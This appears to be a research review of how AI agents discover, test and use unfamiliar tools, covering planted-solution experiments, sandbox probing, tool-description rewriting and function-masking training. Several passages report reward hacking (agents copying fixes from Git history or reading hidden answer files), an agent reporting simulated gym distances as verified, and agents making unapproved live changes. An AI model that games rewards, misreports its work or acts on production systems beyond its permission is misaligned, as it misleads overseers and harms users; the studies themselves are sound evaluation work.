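The researchers who tested changed library functions put the documentation in the prompt. In practice, agents often find such text themselves, in a folder listing or on a command's help page, and have to decide whether it matters. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it, then counted how often agents saw it and how often they used it.

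### Seeing a solution and using it

The team used three existing sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and SWE-Bench Verified covers repairs to software projects. In both, the team put a file such as `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. AppWorld covers everyday tasks in simulated shopping, payment and messaging apps, which the agent operates through a command named `cli`. The team added the command `cli solution` to AppWorld and documented that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

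Discovery is the share of runs in which the solution's file name or command appeared in the agent's terminal. Interaction is the share in which the agent did something with the solution, such as opening the file or calling the command. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. In eight attempts it lists the folder and `solution.sh` appears, and in four of those eight it opens the file. Discovery is 80% and interaction is 40%. The success rate would not show how often the agent used a solution it had seen, because the agent may also solve the task unaided. *Lightweight Tool Probing* also counts investigation and use separately for this reason.

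The table gives percentages of runs for two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The last two columns show how often each model solved the original tasks and the versions with a planted solution.

| Tasks | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Solved, original | Solved, solution planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
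| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |

In the study's headline Terminal-Bench results, these two models and one that the team trained discovered the file in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. The gap was wider for GLM-4.5, an older model, which discovered the file in 91.8% of runs and used it in 35.2%.

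The AppWorld prompt told agents to begin with `cli --help`, so nearly all of them saw the new command. gpt-oss-120b saw it in 97.54% of runs and called it in 0.53%. GLM-4.7 saw it in every run and still failed 38% of them, even though the command would have given it the full solution.

In one AppWorld transcript, gpt-oss-120b had to message the user's roommates and friends who had no account with Venmo, a payment service. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, with `solution` between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting one, and then read the phone app's help page. It had evidently read the name `solution`, but was looking for an app that sends messages.

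### What changed the rate

#### Fewer tools

On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution less often when it had a file-editing tool as well as a shell. The rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in the Terminus harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent. With an editing tool, the model may fall into a familiar routine of finding the faulty code and changing it, though the experiment doesn't test this.

In Engländer and colleagues' SWE-agent results, gpt-oss-120b solved 5.8% of the original tasks with only a shell and 50.8% when it also had the editor. This contradicts their statement that the configurations with the most curiosity also do best on the original benchmarks. Taking the editor away to make the agent more attentive would have meant solving far fewer tasks.

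#### More reasoning

On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased how often it used the file after discovering it, from 17.65% to 45.69%. The model also saw the file more often, in 81% of runs instead of 63%. On SWE-Bench, use after discovery rose from about 2% to 18%. But on AppWorld, the model never called the solution command at the low or medium setting, and almost never did at the high one.

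#### Instructions to investigate

With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23.1% of runs. Telling it to explore the environment first raised this to 29.3%, and also telling it to investigate every discovered file before starting raised it to 37.1%. The same instructions also raised its success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%.

The strictest of these prompts was the team's default for Terminal-Bench, so gpt-oss-120b had been instructed to investigate every file it found when it produced the results in the table above. It still ignored `solution.sh` in more than half of the runs in which it saw the file.

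A reminder had a larger effect. When the harness prompted agents, just after they first saw the documentation, to consider whether anything they had observed was relevant, use rose from 37.1% to 53.3%.

#### Broader training

The team also fine-tuned one version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model on a broad range of terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. The team treats AppWorld as a narrow part of that range because 4 of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks involve the same kind of work with APIs.

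| Tested on | Training tasks | Saw the solution (%) | Used it (%) | Used it after seeing it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | AppWorld only | 98.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| AppWorld | Broad terminal tasks | 90.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld only | 65.2 | 40.8 | 62.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Broad terminal tasks | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63.1 |

On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks on a single attempt than the other version (44.2% against 34.5%), but used the solution about half as often after seeing it. On Terminal-Bench, both versions used the solution file equally often after seeing it, though the narrowly trained one saw it less often. So narrow training reduced attention to a discovered solution only on the tasks the model had practised. Because both versions were fine-tuned, the comparison doesn't show whether either was less attentive than the model they started from.

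Engländer and colleagues suspect, much as Lv and colleagues did, that training on successful examples teaches this habit. They tried three remedies, including examples in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, but none raised the rate of use.

### Whether the agents were avoiding a cheat

A file named `solution.sh` looks like an answer key that somebody forgot to remove. An agent might leave it alone because using it would seem like cheating. The low rates would then be weak evidence about how agents treat manuals, since reading a warning is not cheating.

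Some developers do train models not to use planted answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training copied fixes from a project's Git history and from leftover copies of the code. The developers treated this as reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended work) and removed the material. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes blocking attempts to fetch existing solutions and discarding confirmed cases from the training data. A model trained this way could learn not to use answers it finds. The *Maco-RL* cases also show that agents do not always overlook available solutions.

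In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran almost the reverse of Engländer and colleagues' test. They hid the answers to games such as Wordle in a file system and counted reading them as a hack. Grok 4.1 Fast read the answer in 56.3% of sessions, gpt-oss-120b in 11% and GPT-5.4 in none. In tests on five other models, forbidding hacks made all of them hack less often, so they were at least partly responding to what was allowed. A low rate doesn't prove restraint, though, because the answer was in a subfolder that some agents may never have opened.

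#### What the study's own checks rule out

Engländer and colleagues examined whether agents had deliberately rejected the solution. For runs in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 classified none of these agents as suspecting a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the file in 50.0% of these runs, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 44.6%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9%. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7 classified 99.6% of its own runs as never mentioning the command.

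This check tests for distrust more directly than for concern about cheating. None of the judge's five categories covered an agent that thought using the solution would be dishonest. The judge would probably have classified such a case as preference for the agent's own approach, a category it rarely chose. An agent could also avoid the file without writing down why.

Other results from the study are better evidence against the cheating explanation, at least on Terminal-Bench:

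- When the team named the file `README.md`, the usual name for a project's introductory documentation, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as `solution.sh`. An agent that passes over a file with that name is not avoiding an answer key.
- Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of the tasks. A model with a settled objection to using it would have been more consistent.
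- The prompt had told the agent to investigate every file, so opening this one was part of the job.

The AppWorld result is harder to interpret because the team reports no test of a neutral name there, and use was close to zero at every reasoning setting. The transcript about the phone message appears to show an oversight, but it is only one transcript.

Engländer and colleagues also showed that the model could use a solution. gpt-oss-120b solved 76.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when the task prompt contained the solution, and it found and ran `solution.sh` in 95% of runs when the prompt told it to. This rules out incompetence as the main cause, but not reluctance to cheat, because telling the model to use the solution also gives it permission.

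#### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could vary the content of the planted text while keeping its place and format fixed. In the invented `stash` example, the agent would read the command's help page in every run. In some runs the page would contain a complete fix for the pricing script, and in others a warning that `stash` deletes the local copy. In half of each group, the user would also say that the agent may use anything it finds. Runs without the warning would provide a baseline for how often agents call `stash` on the script.

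| If agents mainly | Use of the planted fix | Response to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid cheating | Low, but much higher with permission | High with or without permission |
| Overlook what they were not looking for | Low, and little changed by permission | Low, and little changed by permission |

No one seems to have published this comparison, but several studies have tested parts of it with evidence that no agent could mistake for an answer key.

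### Ignored evidence that was not a solution

In the closest study, *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environment without planting an answer. They started with terminal tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, identified an assumption that a successful run had relied on, and made it false. The instructions stayed the same, and the task remained solvable.

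One task was to pack two log files into an archive with `tar`, a standard Linux command, with no folder names in front of the file names. The team changed a setting named `TAR_OPTIONS` so that `tar` added `raw/` to the start of each name. In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini got an error when it tried to extract `error.log`. It then listed the archive and saw the unexpected prefix. In one run it suspected an inherited setting, turned the setting off, rebuilt the archive and checked the names. In the other it repeated the same command and gave up.

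Across seven models, average success on the main set of 140 tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4% after the changes. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a working alternative in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Much of Grok's difficulty therefore came after it had noticed a problem. The comparison favours GPT-5.5, because the team kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once in changed form and ran Grok without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 also labelled the transcripts.

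*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 68 failed runs in which the agent received evidence contradicting its mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The sample excludes runs that succeeded because the agent heeded such evidence, so the counts don't measure how often agents ignore contradictions in general.

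Most of this evidence depends on what agents write in their reasoning, which may leave things out. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured agents' beliefs more directly, in 100 cases from a simulated household where an agent's reasoning neglected a new observation. The researchers used a probe question to measure what the agent believed before and after the observation. The belief moved slightly towards the truth but stayed wrong on average. In those cases, at least, the agents were not taking the observation into account without mentioning it.

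#### Newer agents and project documentation

The models that Engländer and colleagues tested are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) includes a small test of newer agents in which the user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in another harness, OpenCode. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies each.

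Six replies per agent is a very small sample. The test also scores only what agents said, so an agent that read the documentation and deferred to the user would get the same score as one that never opened it. Even so, the spread in scores suggests that some current agents handle contradictory documentation well and that the harness still affects whether they do.

### Reacting to a surprise and expecting a result

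Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) cites their study but defines curiosity more strictly. Under its definition, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from the results, chooses some actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned. An agent could open every planted file without doing any of this.

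The distinction matters for unfamiliar tools because a prediction gives the agent something to compare the result with. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing for it by having the agent predict an action's outcome before taking it. A written prediction would have made the missing file in the `stash` example harder to dismiss, though the agent might still have explained it away, as some of Singh and colleagues' agents did.

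### Where to put a warning

Seeing accurate documentation for an unfamiliar tool does not ensure that an agent will change course. The evidence for this can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore warnings, because the planted text was a solution, not a warning.

The position of the information seems to matter a good deal. gpt-oss-120b solved 76.3% of tasks when the solution was in the prompt and 55.9% when it was in a file. When Singh and colleagues used the task instructions to tell models how the environment had changed, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. A company whose `stash` command deletes files would do better to state this in the tool description than in a manual that the agent may open and ignore. The harness could also repeat the warning when the agent is about to make the call, much as the reminder in Engländer and colleagues' test arrived when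 the file first appeared. Neither measure is guaranteed to work, since the agents in the OpenAgent study had the new descriptions in their prompts and sometimes called the old tool anyway.

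## Trying a tool in a sandbox first

Documentation may leave out some of what a tool does, so an agent can learn more by calling the tool in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no lasting harm. In the invented `stash` example, the agent would have discovered the deletion by running the command once on a scratch file and then checking the folder. Repeating such trials in every task would be slow, so several research teams have had agents try their tools in advance and keep what they learned.

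### Lightweight Tool Probing

*Lightweight Tool Probing*, published in November 2026, gives the example of an agent reading a file through an unfamiliar interface. The documentation lists two tools, `open(path)` and `read(handle)`, but doesn't explain what a handle looks like. The agent calls `read` with the file's name and gets an error. It can repeat this mistake in every new task, because it keeps nothing from the last one. Trying the tools first would have shown that `read` needs the handle `open` returns.

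The method has four stages:

1. The model reads the tool descriptions and chooses what to investigate, such as what a call requires, what it changes and how to recover from an error. For the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), it gets 80 trial episodes, each starting from a fresh copy of the environment. It sees what the tools return but no answers to any task.
2. The harness stores each observation as a record $(f, c, r, \delta)$, where $f$ is the tool, $c$ the call, $r$ the raw response and $\delta$ the model's short description of the conditions and effects. The store then stays fixed.
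3. Before each step of a real task, the harness looks for records that share words with the conversation. It shows the agent at most three responses, one per tool and 1,800 characters in all, with a warning that the values come from the sandbox.
4. The agent acts in the live environment and obtains its own values there.

In the file example, the stored response to `open` might be `{"handle": "h_17"}` (an invented value). The agent can't use `h_17`, but it can see that `open` returns a handle, so it opens its own file to get one. When the researchers renamed every identifier in the store, a small model's accuracy on 200 file tasks changed by only half a point. The agents evidently learned the form of the responses rather than copying the values.

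This design gives later agents only what a tool returns, which may not include its side effects. The description $\delta$ can mention a side effect, but the harness uses the description only to find records and never shows it to the agent. Even if trials of `stash` established that the command deletes the local file, a later agent would see at most the response "1 file stashed".

### Three gaps between seeing a tool and using it correctly

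*Lightweight Tool Probing* separates three ways in which an agent can fail to learn about a tool. Let $D = 1$ if the model has seen the tool's documentation, $I = 1$ if it has investigated the behaviour in question, and $Q = 1$ if it has obtained usable evidence. Let $O = 1$ if a later task gives it an opportunity to apply that evidence, and $U = 1$ if it then uses the tool correctly. The gaps are

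$$G_1 = 1 - \Pr(I = 1 \mid D = 1) \quad \text{(never investigated)},$$

$$G_2 = 1 - \Pr(Q = 1 \mid I = 1) \quad \text{(investigated without usable evidence)},$$

$$G_3 = 1 - \Pr(U = 1 \mid Q = 1,\ O = 1) \quad \text{(had evidence but did not use it)}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose an agent sees the documentation of 100 tools, each with one unexplained requirement like the handle. It investigates 80 of them and gets usable evidence about 60. Each of those 60 comes up once in a later task, and the agent uses 45 correctly. Then $G_1 = 20/100 = 0.20$, $G_2 = 20/80 = 0.25$ and $G_3 = 15/60 = 0.25$. More trial episodes might narrow the first gap, and better-chosen calls might narrow the second, but neither would help with the 15 tools that the agent understood and still misused. In Engländer and colleagues' study, many agents listed a folder but never opened the solution file in it, a failure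 that adds to $G_1$.

The experiments score how much of each task an agent covered rather than estimating these gaps. They also distinguish between getting a response from the right tool and giving that tool the right arguments. In one case, an agent had to set a 15,400-pound travel budget in dollars. Without the stored records, it looked up the exchange rate but still entered 15,400, while with them it entered the converted figure, 22,000.

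### Gains on BFCL and other benchmarks

The stored responses raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on BFCL's 800 multi-step tasks from 41.75% to 49.75%. The runs used 9% more tokens than ordinary tool calling, including the trials. The table also includes results for two other models and three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks | Gain (points) | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
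| BFCL | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 800 | 8.00 | 64 |
| BFCL | GLM-5.3 | 800 | 4.50 | 36 |
| BFCL | Qwen3.5-397B | 800 | 1.63 | 13 |
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 585 | 7.52 | 44 |
| WorkBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 210 | 5.24 | 11 |
| ACEBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 | 6.12 | 3 |

The 8-point gain comes from a single pair of runs. Three more pairs, run with a newly built store, averaged 37.04% without the records and 43.33% with them. That 6.29-point gain is the better estimate, and DeepSeek gained a similar 6.17 points on 400 tasks the researchers wrote later.

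Probing has a clearer advantage in token use than in accuracy. EasyTool, which only rewrites the documentation, scored 48.38% on BFCL, and the difference from probing's 49.75% is not statistically significant. But EasyTool used about twice as many tokens as ordinary tool calling.

#### Which part of the records helped

An agent might do better with stored records simply because it has more text to work from. To test this, the researchers gave DeepSeek different kinds of text, cut to the same length at every step.

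| Text added at each step | BFCL tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0 |
| Trial calls without their responses | 36.4 |
| Records from other tools | 38.3 |
| The documentation again | 38.7 |
| Trial calls with raw responses | 40.0 |
| Faithful summaries of the same records | 40.2 |
| Usage instructions based on the records | 40.6 |

The calls alone didn't help, so the benefit came from the responses. Raw responses did about as well as summaries and instructions, which take another model pass to produce. For tools like `stash`, though, a summary could include a side effect that the raw response leaves out.

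When the model called functions at random instead of setting itself goals, it kept 83% of the gain, though random calling would not count as curiosity under Amayuelas and colleagues' definition. The range of tools tried mattered more than how the model chose its calls. With half the usual number of episodes, the agent solved 41% of tasks when the trials covered all eight groups of tools and 38% when they covered four.

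None of the experiments changed a tool's behaviour after the trials. The researchers recommend probing the affected group of tools again after such a change, but someone has to notice the change first. Until then, the trial record is outdated, and an agent may trust it more than other outdated expectations because it shows a real response. A harness that keeps a fingerprint of each tool's definition, as Iyer's does, could detect a change to the definition but not a change to the underlying code alone.

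### ToolObserver

ToolObserver, the method that Hallinan and colleagues tested on OpaqueToolsBench, rewrites tool descriptions after watching an agent attempt whole tasks. It starts with descriptions $D^{(0)}$, which may be empty. In each round $k$, an agent model $M_A$ attempts the tasks, and an editor model $M_E$ revises the descriptions based on the recordings $\mathcal{T}_k$:

$$\mathcal{T}_k = \text{Collect}(D^{(k-1)}, M_A), \qquad D^{(k)} = \text{Reflect}(\mathcal{T}_k, D^{(k-1)}, M_E).$$

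The offline version uses a set of training tasks that share the same tools. The editor works through the recordings in batches and drafts new descriptions for each batch, using the correct answers or a performance score to identify which attempts succeeded. It then merges the drafts and keeps only the rules that recur across batches.

The online version is for a single task with new tools. The agent attempts the task, the editor revises the tool descriptions without seeing the correct answer, and the agent tries again. This continues until the editor makes no more changes or reaches a limit. In the function-calling tests, this took two to four rounds on average. The agent then makes its final attempt with the finished descriptions.

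ToolObserver helped most when the missing information was simple. When GPT-5 saw the tools' real descriptions but not their parameters, ToolObserver raised GPT-5's function-calling score from zero to 86%, within nine points of its score with full documentation. In chess, the share of moves for which GPT-5 chose the right tool rose from 23.5% to 40.1%, closing about two-fifths of the gap to its score with full documentation. On a web-research task with nine specialised search tools, its accuracy rose from 18.1% to 21.9%. When a general search tool was also available, accuracy barely changed (21.8% to 22.1%).

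In the online version, the agent's early attempts at the task are also its experiments, so it uses the tools before it has accurate descriptions of them. These scores don't reflect that drawback, which was harmless in the function-calling tests because the tools only looked things up or did calculations. With `stash`, the editor could write an accurate description only after the agent had uploaded and deleted the file. To use this method safely with tools like `stash`, a company would need a resettable copy of everything the task touches.

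#### Comparison with Play2Prompt

*Play2Prompt* (2025) also rewrites tool descriptions, but it tries out the tools separately from the user's task. It makes trial calls to produce examples of correct use, keeping the most promising candidates at each round, and then uses the examples to test revisions of the documentation. The agent later receives both the examples and the revised documentation.

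| Method | How it tries the tools | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Tool Probing | Once, in a sandbox, before any task | Up to three raw responses per step |
| ToolObserver | During attempts at whole tasks | Rewritten descriptions |
| Play2Prompt | Separate trial calls, before the task | Examples and rewritten documentation |

In Hallinan and colleagues' hardest function-calling test, where the agent saw only meaningless names, GPT-5 scored 80% with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it tested hundreds of tools that were mostly irrelevant to the task. On BFCL, Play2Prompt scored 46.13% with DeepSeek and used 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling. Both comparisons come from teams promoting a rival method, and neither team compared Lightweight Tool Probing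 with ToolObserver.

Improving tool descriptions can also mislead an agent if some improve more than others. In a chess test with three engines of different strengths, Play2Prompt described the second strongest engine clearly but the strongest one poorly. The agent then always chose the second strongest.

### When the tool returns a wrong answer

All these methods depend on a tool's responses being good evidence. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what agents do when the responses are false. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the part of each result that mattered to the answer. A search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one, or the code tool might return a number that was too large or had the wrong sign.

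None of the 14 models consistently resisted the false results across all three tools. The table shows the average percentage of cases in which a model repeated plausible false content in its final answer. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could already answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
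| Document summariser | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code runner | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The last column is the better measure of misplaced trust. An agent usually should believe a search engine over its own memory about a recent event, and it had no direct way of knowing that someone had altered the results. But all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several gave a different answer after seeing a false search result. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the false answer in about half of all cases, and in 33% to 40% of the cases where they had known the right answer.

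Some of this trust seems to come from an expectation about tools in general. Six models repeated a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two situations also differed in whether the models could call tools, so the source of the number may not explain the whole difference.

Models often repeated false results even after noticing a problem. When two Qwen models repeated a false number from the code tool, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of runs, and in most of those runs they had also written down the correct value. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. When Yang and colleagues told models to check conflicting results with further tool calls, the repetition of false results fell from 40% to 30% for code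 and from 75% to 70% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool results were correct.

Saved trial responses can preserve errors of this kind. For example, if the market-data tool returned hour-old prices, a trial would record a price that looks normal, and later agents would see it as an example of what the tool returns. The model would have to compare the price with another source during the trials to find the fault.

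### Success scores and avoided damage

The benchmarks for these methods measure how many tasks an agent completes, not how much damage it avoids. In one BFCL transcript, a user wanted to buy shares but hadn't said how many. The agent using Play2Prompt ordered ten without asking and corrected the order later. It failed the task but received full marks on all three coverage scores in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, which don't penalise an agent for acting too early. A test of avoided damage would need to include tools that can do harm and count the harmful calls agents make with and without trying the tools first.

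A sandbox may also differ from the live system in ways that hide a command's risks. Trying `volumeDelete` in a copy of Railway could have warned PocketOS's agent about the risk to production only if the copy had reproduced how the company's environments shared volumes and what the credential could access. Otherwise, the agent would have learned only that the command deletes a volume, which it already knew.

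#### A dry run that wrote to a live site

Many commands have a `--dry-run` option, which shows what the command would do without doing it. An agent can use it to test a command without copying the system first, provided the option works as the agent expects.

dsiacci, in *My agent's dry-run wrote seven texts to production*, describes a case from September 2026 at GoodBarber, an app platform where the writer runs engineering. An agent was preparing descriptions of the company's website in seven languages. The instructions allowed no changes to the live site except with `--dry-run`. The agent read the script's help page and the code for the option, then ran the script once per language. It put the option before the subcommand `create`. With an invented script name, the difference looks like this:

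```
texts.py --dry-run create    # creates a real text
texts.py create --dry-run    # only shows what it would do
```

The script defined its dry-run option twice, once for the whole program and once for each subcommand. When the agent set the option for the whole program, Python's argument parser turned the dry run on, then turned it off when it applied the subcommand's default. The parser gave no warning, and the agent created seven texts on the live site.

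A colleague had fixed the fault four days earlier, but the agent's server still had the old version. Checking for updates would have prevented the mistake. Running the command for one language and looking for a dry-run message in the output would have limited the mistake to one text. The agent checked the output only after all seven calls. It found seven confirmations and no dry-run messages, so it stopped and reported the problem. It didn't delete the texts, because that would have been another change nobody had approved. The harm was slight, and the company kept the texts.

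The option existed in this case, but an agent that invents an option or misspells a real one will often get an error before anything happens. The spelling can vary even within one program. *RFC*, a forum post about the version-control program Fossil, lists 13 source files that contain `dry-run` and seven that contain `dryrun`, with three files on both lists. According to the post, the error that an outdated spelling would cause is welcome, because a script that stops is safer than one that continues without the protection its author expected.

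A harness can catch many invented options itself. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker that inspects each shell command before it runs. It confirms that the program exists, the shell can parse the line, and the options appear in the program's help text. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. When it ignored one ambiguous kind of option, it wrongly flagged 7% of the valid commands and missed no additional errors. The invalid commands were altered versions of valid ones, so the rates could differ for agents' own mistakes. The GoodBarber command would presumably have passed, since `--dry-run` was a real option and the line was valid.

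### When a check is worth its cost

A check can miss the problem, so the earlier rule for when to check, $pL > c$, needs another factor: $q$, the chance that the check reveals the difference and the agent acts on it. Checking is then worthwhile when

$$p \times q \times L > c.$$

The table adds this factor to the earlier comparison of a search tool and a deletion tool. The figures are the author's own, chosen for illustration.

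| | Search call | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tool differs ($p$) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the check reveals it ($q$) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss ($L$) | 10 seconds | 8 hours (28,800 seconds) |
| Expected saving ($pqL$) | 0.08 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Cost of the check ($c$) | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Checking a single search call isn't worthwhile at any value of $p$ or $q$, because the check takes as much time as the mistake would waste. A check before the deletion would save as much time as it takes even if it revealed the problem only 1 time in 28, so a sandbox doesn't have to match the live system closely to be useful.

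Even harmless tools are worth trying first if agents will use them in many tasks. Suppose an unusual search tool has an even chance of wasting 30 seconds in each task, and trials would prevent this 80% of the time. The trials would save an average of 12 seconds per task, so ten minutes spent on them would be recovered after 50 tasks. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, preparation used as many tokens as 47 to 61 ordinary BFCL tasks.

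False alarms also slow an agent down. Althoubi's program typically checks a command in 2.55 milliseconds once it has read the help text. But if each false alarm delays the agent by ten seconds, a 7% false-alarm rate adds an average of 0.7 seconds per valid command, about 270 times as long as the check itself.

The trial may also be dangerous if the sandbox is really a live system. The agent that gave Prisma a production database as its shadow database, which is meant for disposable data, emptied live tables. In the deletion example, a 1% chance that the "copy" is really the live system adds an expected loss of 288 seconds to the trial, more than the 230 seconds the trial saves. An agent should therefore confirm where a trial will run before it tries anything destructive.

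## Training agents to read definitions instead of names

Trying a tool in a sandbox gives an agent better evidence but doesn't change the model's habits. Some researchers have tried to change those habits by training models on tools with unreliable names, so that the models have to read the descriptions. Others have instead given new tools the names that a model already expects.

### Function masking

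Lin, Wen and colleagues introduced function masking in *Hammer* (2024), where they trained small tool-calling models of the same name for use on phones. They fine-tuned the models on about 60,000 public examples, each with a request, a list of tools and the correct call. In a third of the examples, they masked the names of the tools and parameters by replacing them with random strings of letters and digits.

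In one example, a user asks for the current weather in Sydney, and the list contains four tools. The table shows the right tool before and after masking. Lin and colleagues print only the masked version, so the original names and the random default in the table are invented.

| Part of the example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `get_weather` | `WoDdNSe7e7K5` |
| Tool description | Fetches weather updates for a city | Same |
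| Parameter name | `city` | `LzZsvxUC` |
| Parameter description | The name of the city | Same, with the new default added |
| Default value | `London` | `Kq7vT` |
| Correct call | `get_weather(city="Sydney")` | `WoDdNSe7e7K5(LzZsvxUC="Sydney")` |

The correct call uses the random names, so a model that writes a memorised name gets the example wrong. Masking assigns new random names before each pass through the data, so these are hard to memorise too. Random default values remove another hint, since a default of `London` would reveal that the parameter is a city.

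Another tool in the list gives hourly forecasts and also takes a place name, so the model can't choose between the two by the form of their arguments. It has to read in the descriptions that one gives weather updates and the other a forecast.

Lin and colleagues also made 7,500 examples in which they removed the right tool from the list of available tools and made an empty list the correct answer. These examples train a model against the PlayStation mistake, in which an agent calls an unsuitable tool because nothing better is available. Without them, their 7-billion-parameter model turned down only 16 of 1,115 requests that no available tool could serve. With them, it turned down 745, and it wrongly refused 35 of 2,485 requests it could have served.

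#### What masking added

By September 2024, the largest Hammer model scored just below GPT-4 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The published version of the paper, *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* (2025), also compares Hammer with models trained from the same starting point on the original examples. The table gives average scores out of 100 on five benchmarks for choosing the right tools and filling in their arguments.

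| Starting model | Before training | Original examples | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.8 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7 | 64.7 | 66.2 |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. Masking and the refusal examples together added only 1.5 to 2.4 points, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The gain is small partly because most tools in these benchmarks have helpful names, so a model loses little by relying on them.

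The benefit is clearer when the names are meaningless. On 294 test cases with ordinary names, Hammer got 228 right and xLAM, a model trained on the original examples, got 187. When Lin and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Hammer still got 212 right, but xLAM got only 133. xLAM got 39 fewer right when only the parameter names were masked, and 13 fewer when only the tool names were masked. The two models also differ in ways other than masking, so some of Hammer's advantage may have other causes.

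Masking also has drawbacks. In an experiment that varied the proportion of masked examples, a high proportion slowed learning when the test tools resembled the training tools, though it helped on a different benchmark. Masking also depends on informative descriptions. Lin and colleagues saw almost no benefit on a benchmark with very short descriptions, and warn that masking could do harm if they were even shorter.

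Later work combines name masking with other techniques. *ToolPRM* (2025) trains a model to score function calls while another model is writing them, and masks names in part of the training data. Masking raised the average score on the Berkeley benchmark from 84.9% to 85.6%. The researchers describe masking as a way to make the model rely on context instead of surface cues.

Lin and colleagues also worried about misleading names, such as a `timeout` parameter that used to take a number of seconds and now takes text like "10s". They did not test any, but the OpenAgent study did.

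### Altering the training examples

Lv and colleagues developed perturbation-augmented fine-tuning after finding that supervised fine-tuning had made their agent call familiar tools whose descriptions ruled them out. The method alters some of the successful runs on which the agent trained. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the original training set and $\mathcal{G}$ makes the alterations, the new set is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D} \;\cup\; \alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}),$$

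where $\alpha$ is the proportion of altered examples, normally 0.3. There are three kinds of alteration:

- **Unexpected feedback.** A call that used to succeed now returns a notice, for example that the tool is obsolete and another has replaced it. The example then shows the agent making the corrected call.
- **Dead ends.** A tool returns a fatal error and no alternative exists. The example ends with the agent saying that it can't complete the task.
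- **Changed wording.** A language model rewords the tools' names and documentation or adds meaningless characters to them.

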